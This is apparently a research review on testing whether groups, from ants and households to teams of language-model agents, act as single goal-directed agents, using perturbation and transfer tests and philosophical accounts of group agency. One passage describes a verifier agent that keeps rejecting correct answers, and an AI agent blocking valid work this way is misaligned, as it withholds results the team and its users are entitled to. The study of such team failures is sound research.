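Cao and colleagues proved that, in their model, the level of altruism can be inferred from the members' equilibrium behaviour unless a term in their formula is zero. This exception includes populations whose average position is always zero, because the shared cost depends on that average. They tested the method on 100 simulated agents with an altruism level of 0.1 and recovered that value accurately. They did not then change the environment to see whether altruism is a stable trait of the members or varies with the situation. The difference matters if a regulator wants to use the estimate to design a new policy.

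### Inferring who is acting as a team

A group may also contain several teams, and then it is wrong to assign one goal to everyone or a separate goal to each member. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) developed an algorithm that infers the teams from a few moves. They used a computer game with three hunters, two stags and two hares. One hunter can catch a hare for 1 point, but at least two hunters must reach a stag together to catch it, and they share 20 points. The stags run from nearby hunters, and the game ends with the first catch.

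The algorithm compares several possible team structures. Hunters on a team plan as if a single agent controlled them all and received their combined points. A hunter outside the team chooses the best response to what the others are expected to do. A structure can also combine the two, with one hunter responding to a team formed by the other two. For each structure, the algorithm calculates the value of each move and assigns higher probabilities to better moves. It starts with equal probabilities for all the structures and updates them according to how well each structure predicted the observed moves, much as Orseau and colleagues did with goals and rules. Here, the result also determines which hunters belong to the agent.

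Shum and colleagues showed nine scenes with different layouts to 37 people in the United States. They watched a few moves at a time and rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The algorithm's inferences closely followed their average ratings. In one scene, a hunter seemed to be following another towards a stag but then turned back for a hare, which changed both the people's and the algorithm's conclusions. The algorithm generally became confident sooner than people did, but in another scene people recognised a team faster, and the algorithm matched them better if it started with a higher probability of cooperation.

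In another experiment with the same scenes, people predicted each hunter's next move. The algorithm's predictions correlated with theirs at more than 0.7, a higher correlation than that of a model in which hunters reason about one another but never plan jointly. This shows that the algorithm predicts much as people do, and that joint planning is an important part of how people understand groups. The researchers compared the algorithm with the participants' predictions and not with the choices of real hunters, so the experiment does not show how accurately either would predict a real group.

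The algorithm was tested on nine layouts, but it started afresh in each one. In a transfer test, it would infer a team in one scene and predict the same hunters' behaviour in another. A useful change would be to raise a hare's value from the usual 1 point to 12 just as two hunters are about to catch a stag. A hunter who cares only about their own score should take the hare, since 12 points is more than their 10-point share of the stag. A team should continue after the stag, since it is worth 20 points in total. If the hare were still worth 1 point, a self-interested hunter and a team would both choose the stag.

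### Does a household act as one agent?

Economists have used records of household spending to test single-agent models of small human groups. The traditional model treats a couple as one consumer with one set of preferences and one budget. It implies that the couple's spending depends on their total income, not on which partner receives it. This prediction is called income pooling.

Suppose a father receives £150 a week and a mother £50, and a reform moves £8 from his income to hers. Their total is still £200, so the single-agent model predicts no change in what they buy. In a simple component-level model, each partner controls spending in proportion to their income, so the amount the mother controls rises from £50 to £58. This model predicts that their purchases will change if her priorities differ from his.

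Britain made a similar change in the late 1970s. Child benefit replaced a smaller family allowance and a tax allowance that had mostly raised fathers' take-home pay. From April 1979, the new benefit paid £4 a week for each child, usually to the mother. In *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (1997), Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found that spending on women's and children's clothing then rose relative to spending on men's clothing, and they concluded that couples did not pool their income.

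This perturbation had no randomly chosen control group, so other changes in those years could have affected the result. In 2005, Julie Hotchkiss reported that spending on women's clothing had also risen relative to men's among couples without children, who did not receive the benefit. This weakens the evidence from women's clothing, but childless couples cannot be used to check the result for children's clothing. In 2008, Jennifer Ward-Batts studied the reform using data on individual households and again rejected income pooling. The evidence still favours a model with two decision-makers, though the reform probably did not cause the whole change in clothing purchases.

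A household could also pass the pooling test without making decisions together. If one partner decides everything, that partner's preferences predict the household's purchases no matter who receives the money. Passing would support a single-agent model of the household's behaviour but would not show whose goal the model describes.

Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori used price changes instead of changes in who receives the income. In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (1998), they tested a condition called Slutsky symmetry on Canadian spending surveys. If a consumer has one stable set of preferences and receives just enough extra money to make up for each price rise, a £1 rise in the price of tea must change coffee purchases by the same amount as a £1 rise in the price of coffee changes tea purchases. Browning and Chiappori rejected this condition for couples but not for people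 living alone.

The comparison with single people matters because their result could otherwise mean that the standard theory of consumers is wrong for everyone. It suggests that the problem lies in treating two people as one. Browning and Chiappori then tested a model in which a couple never wastes an opportunity to make one partner better off without harming the other. Such a couple maximises a weighted sum of the partners' preferences, but prices and incomes can change the weights. With fixed weights, the couple would behave as one agent. With changing weights, the table *S* of compensated price effects takes the form

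*S* = Σ + *uv*′,

where Σ is symmetric, *u* describes how purchases respond to a change in the weights, and *v* describes how prices change the weights. Browning and Chiappori did not reject this model for couples. It is a weaker claim than symmetry and therefore harder to refute, since it restricts the price effects only when the data distinguish at least five goods.

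## Have teams of language models been tested in this way?

Teams of language models have been only partly tested in this way. No study published by late 2026 seems to have fitted both a goal model and a model of the members to the same team of language models, disturbed the team in a new way, and scored both sets of predictions. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* has a framework that would allow such a comparison, but tried it on simulated voters. Researchers have predicted how teams behave from measurements of single members, sometimes under conditions left out of the fitting, and have damaged teams in several ways. But they have mostly compared their models of the members with simpler ones, and hardly ever with goal models.

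### The same goal in four teams

Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, gave the same goal to four teams, each of 81 copies of a single language model. The copies occupied a wrap-around grid on which each had six neighbours. Each copy chose one of three roles, and its prompt gave the goal that no two neighbours should share a role. A copy saw only its own role and its neighbours' roles, had no memory and could not send messages. It could also roll a die whose weights it set.

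A team can easily get stuck in this task. Suppose a copy shares its role with one neighbour, while two neighbours have the second role and three have the third. The copy has one conflict now and would have two or three if it switched, so it has no reason to switch, and the conflict remains. To get unstuck, some copy has to accept an extra conflict for a while.

Before running the teams, Wang put a single copy of each model in this position 96 times. Claude Opus 5.5 rolled the die and moved in 21 trials, and the other three models almost never did. A simulation based on these rates gave the Claude team a 0.94 probability of removing every conflict within 40 rounds, and each of the other teams at most 0.08. In the actual runs, the Claude team succeeded from both of its starting arrangements, in rounds 22 and 34. After 40 rounds, the teams of GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B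 still had 17, 17 and 22 conflicts.

Wang did not score a goal model, but one that relied on the shared goal and gave every team a 0.9 probability of success would have a log loss of 7.12 over these five runs, compared with at most 0.37 for the simulation. That gives odds of at least 850 to 1 against the goal model. Defending it by adding that three of the language models cannot escape from such positions would treat their habits as limits on their abilities, since all four had the same die and could have used it. Five runs on one task are still thin evidence, and Wang did not disturb the teams once they had started.

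A second experiment tested the effect of taking the die away. Twelve copies moved round a three-lane track, six in each direction, with the goal of travelling smoothly. If a group pursues its goal, an extra ability such as the die should not hinder it. In an average round, about half as many copies of GPT-6.2 Astra were blocked with the die as without it. But the Claude copies took longer to settle into one-way lanes with the die, doing so in round 76 instead of 62 from one starting arrangement and in round 72 instead of 49 from the other. Wang ran each combination once, so the delay could be due to chance.

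### A guessing game without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether a team is more than a collection of separate agents. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They did not see one another's guesses or know the number of players.

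If the target is 73 and all ten agents guess 7, the total is 70, and if they all move to 8, it is 80. Identical agents therefore swing between too low and too high, and they can succeed only if some guess 7 while others guess 8. Riedl simulated groups of agents that follow a strict binary search, always guessing the middle of the remaining range. These groups solved the game only when the target was divisible by the group size.

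Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended binary search. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement them.

The analysis used three information measures. The first measures how well two agents' present guesses predict their next ones. It splits this information into what only one agent's guess provides, what either guess provides (redundancy), and what appears only when both guesses are known (synergy). Synergy occurs, for example, when the next guesses depend only on whether the two present guesses are on the same side of average, because neither present guess then helps with prediction unless the other is also known.

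The second measure concerns the whole group. Let *V*ₜ be the group's error in round *t* and *X*ₖ,ₜ agent *k*'s guess, measured from an equal share of the target. With *I* for the information that one quantity gives about another, the score is

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

The score is positive when the group's error predicts its own future better than the sum of the members' separate contributions. If ten identical agents alternate regularly between guessing too high and too low, the group's error gives one bit of information about the next round. Each agent's guess also gives one bit, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. The third measure is how much information three agents' guesses together give about the group's next error, and how much of it the best pair gives alone.

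Small samples can produce apparent structure by chance, so Riedl compared the scores with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses among agents within each round, which keeps the group's total but destroys any lasting roles. Another cut each game into short blocks of rounds and rearranged them, which breaks patterns that last longer than a block.

On the whole-group measure, the typical score was above the shuffled level under all three prompts. However, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance. The evidence therefore comes from small differences pooled over hundreds of groups. On the pairwise measure, 37 per cent of groups passed with the plain prompt, 44 per cent with personas and 18 per cent with the instruction to think about others.

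The choice of baseline could reverse the result. In a version of the pairwise analysis that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, Riedl tried two baselines. When Riedl removed a simple trend over time, the plain and persona groups showed synergy, and the groups told to think about others did not. When Riedl instead removed the behaviour expected of binary-search agents, only the groups told to think about others showed synergy. Modelling the members as binary-search agents thus accounted for the apparent synergy in the plain and persona groups.

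The third prompt was also the only one under which three agents' guesses reliably predicted the group's next error, but adding a third agent's guesses to those of the best pair barely improved the prediction. Groups given this prompt were the most predictable, but their success rate did not differ significantly from that of the other groups. Riedl found similar variation among four other models.

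| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

If the targets were evenly spread, about one in ten would be divisible by ten, so the smallest model did about as well as the binary-search agents would have. Qwen3 often got stuck reasoning about why 8 was too low and 9 too high, so Riedl added an instruction to repeat its last guess if it reconsidered more than once. Its success rates therefore reflect Riedl's fix, which is similar to the engineer's overnight change to the box-pushing robots.

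### Structure is not recovery

All these measurements come from undisturbed games. Riedl changed the prompts before play began but did not alter the target or damage a member during a game. The measures show how the members' guesses are related while the group works normally, but a tightly coordinated group can still depend on every member being present. Even in these games, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, although groups with more of both did better.

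The game would suit a perturbation test well. An experimenter could replace one of the ten agents with a program that always guesses 50. With a target of 73, the other nine would need to total 23, which is possible, so a goal model predicts success. Nine binary-search agents would instead alternate between guessing 2 each, for a group total of 68, and 3 each, for a group total of 77. They would fail at 73 but succeed at 77, a target that ten of them could not reach. The experimenter could therefore choose targets on which the goal model and the binary-search model disagree. A model fitted to the real agents' guesses in undisturbed games would be a stronger baseline than binary search, and the experimenter could fix the probabilities from both it and the goal model before introducing the program.

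### Predicting a team from its members

Researchers have made more progress with component-level models, because they can put a language model in any situation and ask it the same question hundreds of times. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used a game in which random pairs of agents each choose one of two words. Both agents gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, which gives 1,365 possible memories. The researchers measured how likely an agent was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of any size. The simulations agreed closely with groups of real language models at sizes small enough to run.

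The goal of agreeing on a word predicts agreement but not which word will win, since both words earn the same points. The measured probabilities predict the winner and how the odds change with group size. With the words "White" and "African", GPT-4o agents started neutral, but they settled on "African" 60 per cent of the time in groups of three, 72 per cent in groups of ten and 98 per cent in groups of 100. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", yet groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For two word pairs, large Llama groups often failed to agree, which the goal does not predict. However, the largest groups existed only in simulation, and each agent was told to maximise its own points, so agreement was never the group's assigned goal.

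A model of the members can also fail when conditions change. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1 per cent of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the same proportion, the agent did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Predictions based on the proportion alone were wrong about when a post would spread, and the errors grew as the agents' numbers of contacts became more unequal. Predictions that used both the number of sharing contacts and the total number of contacts closely matched the full simulations on all three networks tested. If a model of the members predicts badly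 after an experimenter rewires a team, the reason may be that the members were measured in the wrong context, so the failure would not by itself support a goal model.

The most thorough held-out scoring is in *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), which reports on about 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents. The agents exchanged messages for eight rounds about a mathematics problem or a political statement. The fitted model predicts an agent's next opinion from its own leaning and the opinions of its friendly and unfriendly contacts. El and colleagues fitted the model on random networks and tested it on new questions and on three kinds of network not used in the fitting. For GPT-4o-mini, it predicted the next opinions on those new networks with 85 to 98 per cent accuracy, on a scale adjusted so that assuming nobody changes their mind scores 50. Accuracy was lower, at 60 to 89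 per cent, when the model predicted all eight rounds from the starting opinions.

This is a transfer test of a component-level model, but the model was compared only with an assumption of no change, a model without social influence, and a model in which everyone responds to the average opinion. For the mathematics problems, an obvious goal model would predict that the group reaches the right answer, and groups did switch from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Scoring that goal model on the same new networks would have allowed a comparison between it and the component-level model.

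*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) adds a disturbance, using a group's undisturbed behaviour to forecast how far a stubborn minority will shift its decisions.

### Faulty members and competing goals

Software engineers test reliability by causing failures on purpose, and some now do this to teams of language models. *MA-Mesh* (2026) describes three kinds of fault: stopping an agent mid-task, altering its prompt, and corrupting the messages between agents. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compares matched runs with and without communication faults, including silent failures. These are suitable perturbations, but the number of tasks a team still completes does not show which model of the team predicted its recovery. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) offers a component-level explanation in which recovery depends on whether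 later stages can work out again what an earlier stage got wrong.

A member can also make a group fail without malfunctioning. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and asked them to contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total fell short of 120, everyone lost their remaining units with probability *p*. A group reaches exactly 120 when everyone contributes 2 every round. If one player instead contributes nothing in the last round, the total is 118, and the others learn of this too late to make up the difference. In groups that mixed two models, such a shortfall often caused failure, while groups that had contributed more than necessary could still reach the target.

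Huynh and colleagues also varied the risk *p* from 0 to 1 in 11 steps. Each player expects to keep 40(1 − *p*) units if nobody contributes and 20 if everyone contributes an equal share, so a group that maximises its expected payoff should contribute nothing when *p* is below ½ and 120 when it is above. Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive risk, which is evidence against the goal of maximising expected payoff. The results fit a fixed rule of contributing 2 units a round, but they also fit the goal of reaching the target whatever the risk, and the prompt included the statement that the group "must" reach it. Milder wording made little difference. Telling players that only their own cash mattered reduced most models' contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then switched from low contributions at low risk to an equal share at high risk.

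In teams with specialised roles, a member can pursue its own task at the expense of the team's. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) call this goal drift in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. One of their examples is a verifier that keeps rejecting correct answers because its role is to approve only answers beyond doubt. They added a supervisor to a five-role team that searched for answers to questions. The supervisor was given the overall goal and could attach advice to a message or send it back. They scored the team's answers from 0 to 100 on seven sets of test questions.

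| Supervisor | Average score | Agent turns per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.49 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, at every handover | 35.34 | 24.1 |
| Trained, at every handover | 47.83 | 11.9 |

Giving the team's goal to one more member, a supervisor, made the team perform worse until the supervisor had learned when and how to intervene. A model that includes the goal but not the supervisor's skill would not predict this. The trained supervisor raised scores mainly on questions that needed several pieces of evidence, and scores fell on two of the three sets of simpler questions. The study measures the effect of a repair but does not test whether the original team would have recovered from a new fault.

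### What 260 configurations predict

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) is the broadest attempt to forecast team performance. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared five ways of organising agents, including a single agent, across three families of language models and six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), for a total of 260 configurations. They kept the task prompts, tools and computing budgets the same, so the stated goal alone gives no reason to expect one arrangement to do better than another.

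Their predictor uses measures of coordination, such as how much a team amplifies its members' errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier version of the study, also lists the model's general capability, the number of agents, the number of tools and a single agent's score as inputs. The predictor is therefore a rival to a goal model, although it summarises the members' interactions without simulating them. On configurations not used to fit it, it explained about 37 per cent of the variation in performance and picked the best arrangement 87 per cent of the time. A simpler rule, that extra agents rarely help once a single agent scores above a certain level, correctly predicted whether teamwork would help in 94 per cent of validation configurations on two software benchmarks.

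Choosing an arrangement is easier than predicting an exact score, so the 87 per cent and 37 per cent figures are compatible. Neither measures recovery, because the held-out cases were other combinations of model, task and organisation, all working normally. Kim and colleagues could extend the study by disabling a member in each configuration and testing whether the fitted predictor or the unchanged goal better forecasts the loss in performance.

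### Confounds in teams of language models

Researchers have to infer an ant colony's goal from behaviour, whereas designers of language model teams usually write the goal into every prompt. That removes some doubt about which goal to test, but success may then show only that each member can follow an instruction. Riedl's prompts contained both the group's goal and a recommended rule, binary search, so success could come from the team pursuing the goal or from each member following the rule. An experimenter could give some members only their local tasks and see whether the team still compensates for a fault, or change the goal in one prompt and see whether the others restore the original outcome.

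Team members also tend to be copies of one base model, so they may share the same faults, and they may agree because they had the same training rather than because they influenced one another. Running the copies separately and combining their answers would show how much they agree without interacting. Using different base models in one team also helps separate the effects of influence from those of shared training. El and colleagues' model still predicted next opinions with about 80 per cent accuracy in groups that were half GPT-5.6 and half DeepSeek agents.

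Many teams have an orchestrator, a lead agent that divides up the work and checks the results. If the orchestrator notices a fault and reassigns the task, a single-agent model will predict the team's recovery well, but the agent it describes may be the orchestrator rather than the team. To test this, experimenters could hide the fault from the orchestrator or freeze its plan before causing the fault. They would also need to decide how long to give the other agents to readapt. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* that agents often continue with an outdated plan long after a partner has visibly changed strategy.

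Finally, a team may fail because the new task is too hard for its members. Arghal and colleagues varied the difficulty for a single agent while keeping its goal, reaching the target square, fixed. They used five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten random grids for each combination. Riedl's preliminary games did something similar for teams by varying group size from 3 to 15. Each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent, so the odds for 15 agents were a little over a third of those for three. If a fault makes the task harder, the team's results should be compared with results on an undisturbed task of the same difficulty.

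In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) automated much of the rest of the procedure for single agents. Their program finds an assumption that a successful run depended on, such as where a tool is located, changes the environment to make that assumption false, and checks that the task can still be done. The agents they tested did substantially worse on the changed tasks. The same method could generate new disturbances for a team, including changes that make one member's assumptions about another's behavior false.

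## What do success and failure show about whether the group is an agent?

When a group passes a perturbation test, researchers have correctly predicted its behaviour from a single goal across the range of changes they tried. Philosophers disagree about what else a group needs to count as an agent, so passing is stronger evidence of agency on some views than on others.

### What a passed test is worth

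*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defends a "mild realism" on which beliefs are real as long as talk of beliefs predicts behaviour well. If we extend this to groups, passing a perturbation or transfer test is direct evidence that the group is an agent, and passing under more varied changes is stronger evidence. A group that finds its way round short walls but not long ones would be an agent of limited competence.

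Christian List and Philip Pettit ask for more in their book *Group Agency* (2011), saying that a group agent needs its own representations of how things are and motivations about how they should be. It must also respond to reasons, for example by dropping a belief when the evidence turns against it. This is harder for a group than for a person. Suppose three guides have to decide whether to lead a party through a tunnel, and all agree that they should go only if it is both dry and wide enough.

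| Guide | Is it dry? | Is it wide enough? | Should we go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each guide's answers are consistent, but the majority answers to the three questions contradict each other. The guides could avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and deriving the answer to the third. The party would then go, although two of the three guides would have voted against going. List and Pettit rely heavily on cases like this to argue that a group's judgements can be more than a tally of its members' judgements.

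On this view, a passed test shows that the group acts as an agent would, but the experimenter still has to find out whether the group holds a joint view of its situation and revises it. The experimenter can test this by changing only the group's information. If someone tells the guides at breakfast that the tunnel flooded overnight, a group that acts on its beliefs will change its route before anyone reaches the water. The simulated robots that brought a box round a corner by posting stand-ins would do badly on this test, because they can't learn about a corner until they lose sight of the lamp.

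Enactivists, who start from the way living things keep themselves alive, set a different standard for agency. Stapleton and Froese (2015) apply three conditions to groups in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea*. The group must mark itself off as an individual, so that its boundary does not depend on what interests an observer. It must drive its exchanges with its surroundings more than the surroundings do. And its goals must come from its own need to continue existing. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three, but existing teams of software agents do not, however well they recover from faults, because people chose their members and goals.

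Stapleton and Froese think a flock of birds may meet the first two conditions but not the third. Simulated birds form a flock by avoiding collisions, matching their neighbours' velocity and staying near the centre. The flock exists only as long as the birds follow these three rules, so it cannot adjust itself when its existence is at risk. Colonies of ants, bees and termites are their clearest case of collective agency. A colony identifies its members by chemical markers, raises new workers, guards its entrances and regulates its temperature and food supply.

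This affects how much the experiments on ants carrying food can show. The carrying team breaks up when the load reaches the nest, and it doesn't raise new members or guard a boundary. For an enactivist, the candidate agent is the colony, which needs the food, and the carrying team is a temporary part of it. A more relevant experiment would threaten something the colony needs, for instance by warming the nest or removing its stores, and test whether the colony restores it.

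A passed test can also support the claim that several people's actions together have a goal, without settling whether the group has goals of its own. Butterfill and Sinigaglia point out that "the leaves fell from the tree" describes each leaf, whereas "the leaves blocked the drain" describes what the leaves did together. Similarly, a goal can belong to each action separately or to all of them together. If several people each drop one cigarette end into a drain and count on the rest to build up, their actions together have the goal of blocking it.

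### A ball in a bowl also comes back

The marble in a bowl has both persistence and plasticity, so it would pass any test that only displaced it or changed its starting point. That is a good reason to block its route as well. Suppose someone glues a small U-shaped fence to the side of the bowl, with the open end facing uphill. A marble inside the fence stays there because the only way out is uphill. Adding "cannot climb" to the marble's list of abilities would only copy the slope into the goal model.

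Watson (2023) defines goal-directed behaviour partly by delayed gratification, the ability that Zhang and colleagues looked for in their sorting lists. But momentum can produce behaviour that looks the same. Without friction, a marble released 10 centimetres above the bottom of the bowl will climb over any ridge lower than 10 centimetres on its way down. A load that ants are carrying can swing along a wall and get round its end for a similar reason. To rule out momentum, the experimenter can start the group from rest inside a trap.

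Barandiaran and Rama give another reason to exclude the marble. If a goal is just the state in which a system settles, the system can never fail, because it reaches its goal wherever it ends up. If a marble got stuck in a dent, the dent would be its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They add that a goal normally stops attracting behaviour once it is satisfied, and the next goal takes over. Someone who has had a drink stops looking for a glass, but a marble rolls back to the bottom of the bowl however often someone moves it.

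A group can look purposeful even when its members follow simple rules. *From simple rules to quasi intentionality* (Sarosiek, 2025) simulates ants that build barriers of pine needles, and proposes three signs of purposeful organisation: building before a disturbance, improving the barrier over time and rebuilding it after partial removal. The simulated ants cannot represent a future threat. They start early because their program makes them respond to the density of needles nearby, but this would look like foresight to an observer who had not seen the program. Sarosiek calls this kind of organisation "quasi intentionality" and does not attribute intentions to the ants.

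### Is one leader doing the work?

A group can pass a test because one of its members, or someone outside it, is an agent with the goal being tested. For example, sheep can enter a pen by a new gate when the usual one is shut, as the goal "all the sheep in the pen" predicts. But the sheep may only be avoiding a dog, which is following the whistle of a shepherd who has that goal.

Misleading the suspected leader is a better test than removing them, because removal also takes away a worker. If the shepherd wrongly believes that the open gate is on the north side, and the sheep go north even though they can see the open gate to the south, the shepherd's beliefs are steering the group. In a human group, the experimenter should also tell the other members that they may disagree, because following an experienced leader can be a sensible joint policy.

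Watson requires the competence to belong to the whole system, not to its parts or its design. A system can acquire such competence by learning through changes in how its parts are related. One possible test is therefore to keep all the members but change who works with whom. If the group's skill lies in its working relationships, performance should drop after the change, even though each person is as capable as before. If performance stays the same, the skill probably lies in the individuals or in a procedure they all know.

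How much a leader matters depends on the view of agency. Dennett could count a group with a leader as an agent, just as we count a person as one although the brain does the planning. A shepherded flock differs only because the flock without the shepherd is the wrong system to predict. On List and Pettit's view, a group that always adopts one member's opinions will be as consistent as that member, but it has no judgements of its own. Enactivists would not count the flock as an agent, because its goal comes from someone else's needs.

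### If a model of the parts predicts everything

A complete component-level model would predict everything the goal model gets right, and also the cases it gets wrong, so it is fair to ask what a group agent could add. Dennett's reply uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. This rule predicts the whole future of the grid without error.

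Mathematicians have proved that some arrangements of these cells work as general-purpose computers, so a large enough grid could play chess. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10 trillion cells. Someone who knew that the machine was playing chess could predict its next move by working out what a good player would do, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. This prediction will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may damage the machine. Dennett still considers the chess player a real pattern in the grid, even though chess is not part of the rule for the cells.

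His test for a real pattern is whether some description of the data is shorter than a complete list. One of his examples is a picture of 900 dots in alternating runs of ten black and ten white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If a random fraction *e* of the dots are the wrong colour, one can instead describe the runs briefly and then list the exceptions, which takes about

900 × [−*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)] bits.

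Specifying which dots are wrong takes 73 bits when 1 per cent are wrong and 730 bits when a quarter are. When half are wrong, it takes 900 bits, so there is no saving and no pattern left. With a quarter wrong, someone betting on the runs would still win three times out of four.

This reply shows that a pattern in a group's behaviour can be real even when the parts explain it completely. It does not show that the pattern makes the group an agent, since a row of black and white bars is also a real pattern. For that, a goal has to describe the group's behaviour better than other short descriptions do, such as the rules for ants that pull and lift. Dennett accepts that when predictions from physics and from goals conflict, the prediction from physics takes precedence, though it usually requires too much computation to be practical. He also accepts that two observers could attribute different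 beliefs to the same person, make different bets on what the person will do, and both do well in the long run. He thinks that in some such cases no further fact would show which observer was right. By the same reasoning, two different goals could describe one group equally well.

List's reply draws on his work with the philosopher Peter Menzies, in which he argued that a cause should make a difference to its effect, so that without the cause the effect would not have happened. Suppose a committee of five approves a rescue by three votes to two, with Ana, Ben and Cleo in favour. If those three had not all voted yes, Dan would most likely have voted yes in Cleo's place, and the committee would still have approved the rescue. The existence of a majority therefore made the difference, not the exact pattern of votes. Sixteen of the 32 possible voting patterns contain a majority in favour, and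 any of them would have led to the same decision. Dennett makes a similar point about a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which attracts more people in New York than in Tokyo. The sign's meaning to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or lettering does.

List's argument shows that the best explanation can be at the group level, but it doesn't show that the group is an agent, because a majority is not a goal. The argument also depends on the outcome not being sensitive to lower-level details. Those details did matter in the robot swarm that headed for a beacon, where robots with dead motors held the others back far more than completely dead ones. An experimenter can check how far List's argument applies by replacing or rearranging the members while keeping the goal fixed. If the outcome stays the same through all of these changes, there is a strong case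 for a group-level explanation.

Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* sets two requirements for any scientific account of agency, which he calls causal location and explanatory indispensability. List's argument can help meet the first by giving group-level facts a causal role. The second is harder to meet for a small group with known rules, such as ten robots, because we can already explain the group's behavior easily by modeling its members.

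### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the formal model the researcher chose, rather than a property of the system itself, and that several interpretations can fit equally well. They say existing measures fail for a maze without cheese, or for a stone that "wants" cheese but cannot move, because acting at random is then as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and used a second program to predict each network's task from its weights, but the predictions were no better than chance. They conclude that systems can realise the same goal in many ways, so there may be no particular internal state to look for.

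The best reply is that a relation can be objective. Whether a key opens a lock depends on both the key and the lock, but anyone can check it. Once the modellers have fixed the goal, the group's abilities, the range of changes and the scoring rule, other people can repeat the trials and should get the same result apart from chance. The maze without cheese is a badly chosen test, and adding cheese fixes it. The experiment with neural networks counts against reading goals from weights, but not against behavioural tests, because each network's answers to examples from both tasks would probably show which task it had learned.

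Rajcic and Søgaard would accept part of this reply. They think the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They also recommend simulating agents under varying constraints, which is close to a perturbation test. However, the modeller still has to make choices. For example, the data do not determine whether to test for the goal "the box at the lamp" or "the box out of the hall", and a group might pass for both. A result therefore applies to a particular group, goal and range of changes, and is not a general score for the group's agency.

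Biologists have a related dispute about organisms. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, criticise the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that such claims are either untestable or restate ordinary questions about which mechanisms cause what, and at which scale. They ask, for example, whether death was the goal of a stem cell that dies instead of developing into another kind of cell. A goal inferred from an outcome cannot explain that outcome, so the goal needs an independent basis.

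For organisms without complex minds, DiFrisco and Gawne find that basis in natural selection. Males of the marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season. This is "good" for them in the biological sense only if males that do it leave more offspring. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), DiFrisco also worries that agency is a psychological concept and could suggest a hidden self-awareness in all living things. Ball objects in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that the critics chose a broad target, but he agrees that claims as bold as those they describe would need strong proof.

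Perturbation tests answer the objection of circularity, because the modeller names the goal before the change and can turn out to be wrong. For example, ants cleared beads around tuna oil when they had no load to carry, which contradicted a goal that someone could have named in advance. Natural selection has not shaped committees or robot swarms as groups, but a founding document or a designer's instructions can provide an independent basis for their goals. The objection that goal models restate questions about mechanism is harder to answer. Even when a goal model of a group passes, the members and their interactions produce all of the group's behaviour. Passing supports a claim about prediction, but gives no reason to believe that the whole exerts an additional force.

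### A flock that seems to know more than its birds

Some researchers look for group agency in a group's statistics instead of its goals. In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) simulated 100 birds using active inference, a theory in which agents act to reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense. Each bird expected to face the same way as its neighbours. As the birds lined up, a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket formed around many of them. Once the states of the birds that form this boundary are known, the birds inside provide no further information about those outside. The researchers treat everything within the boundary as an emergent agent.

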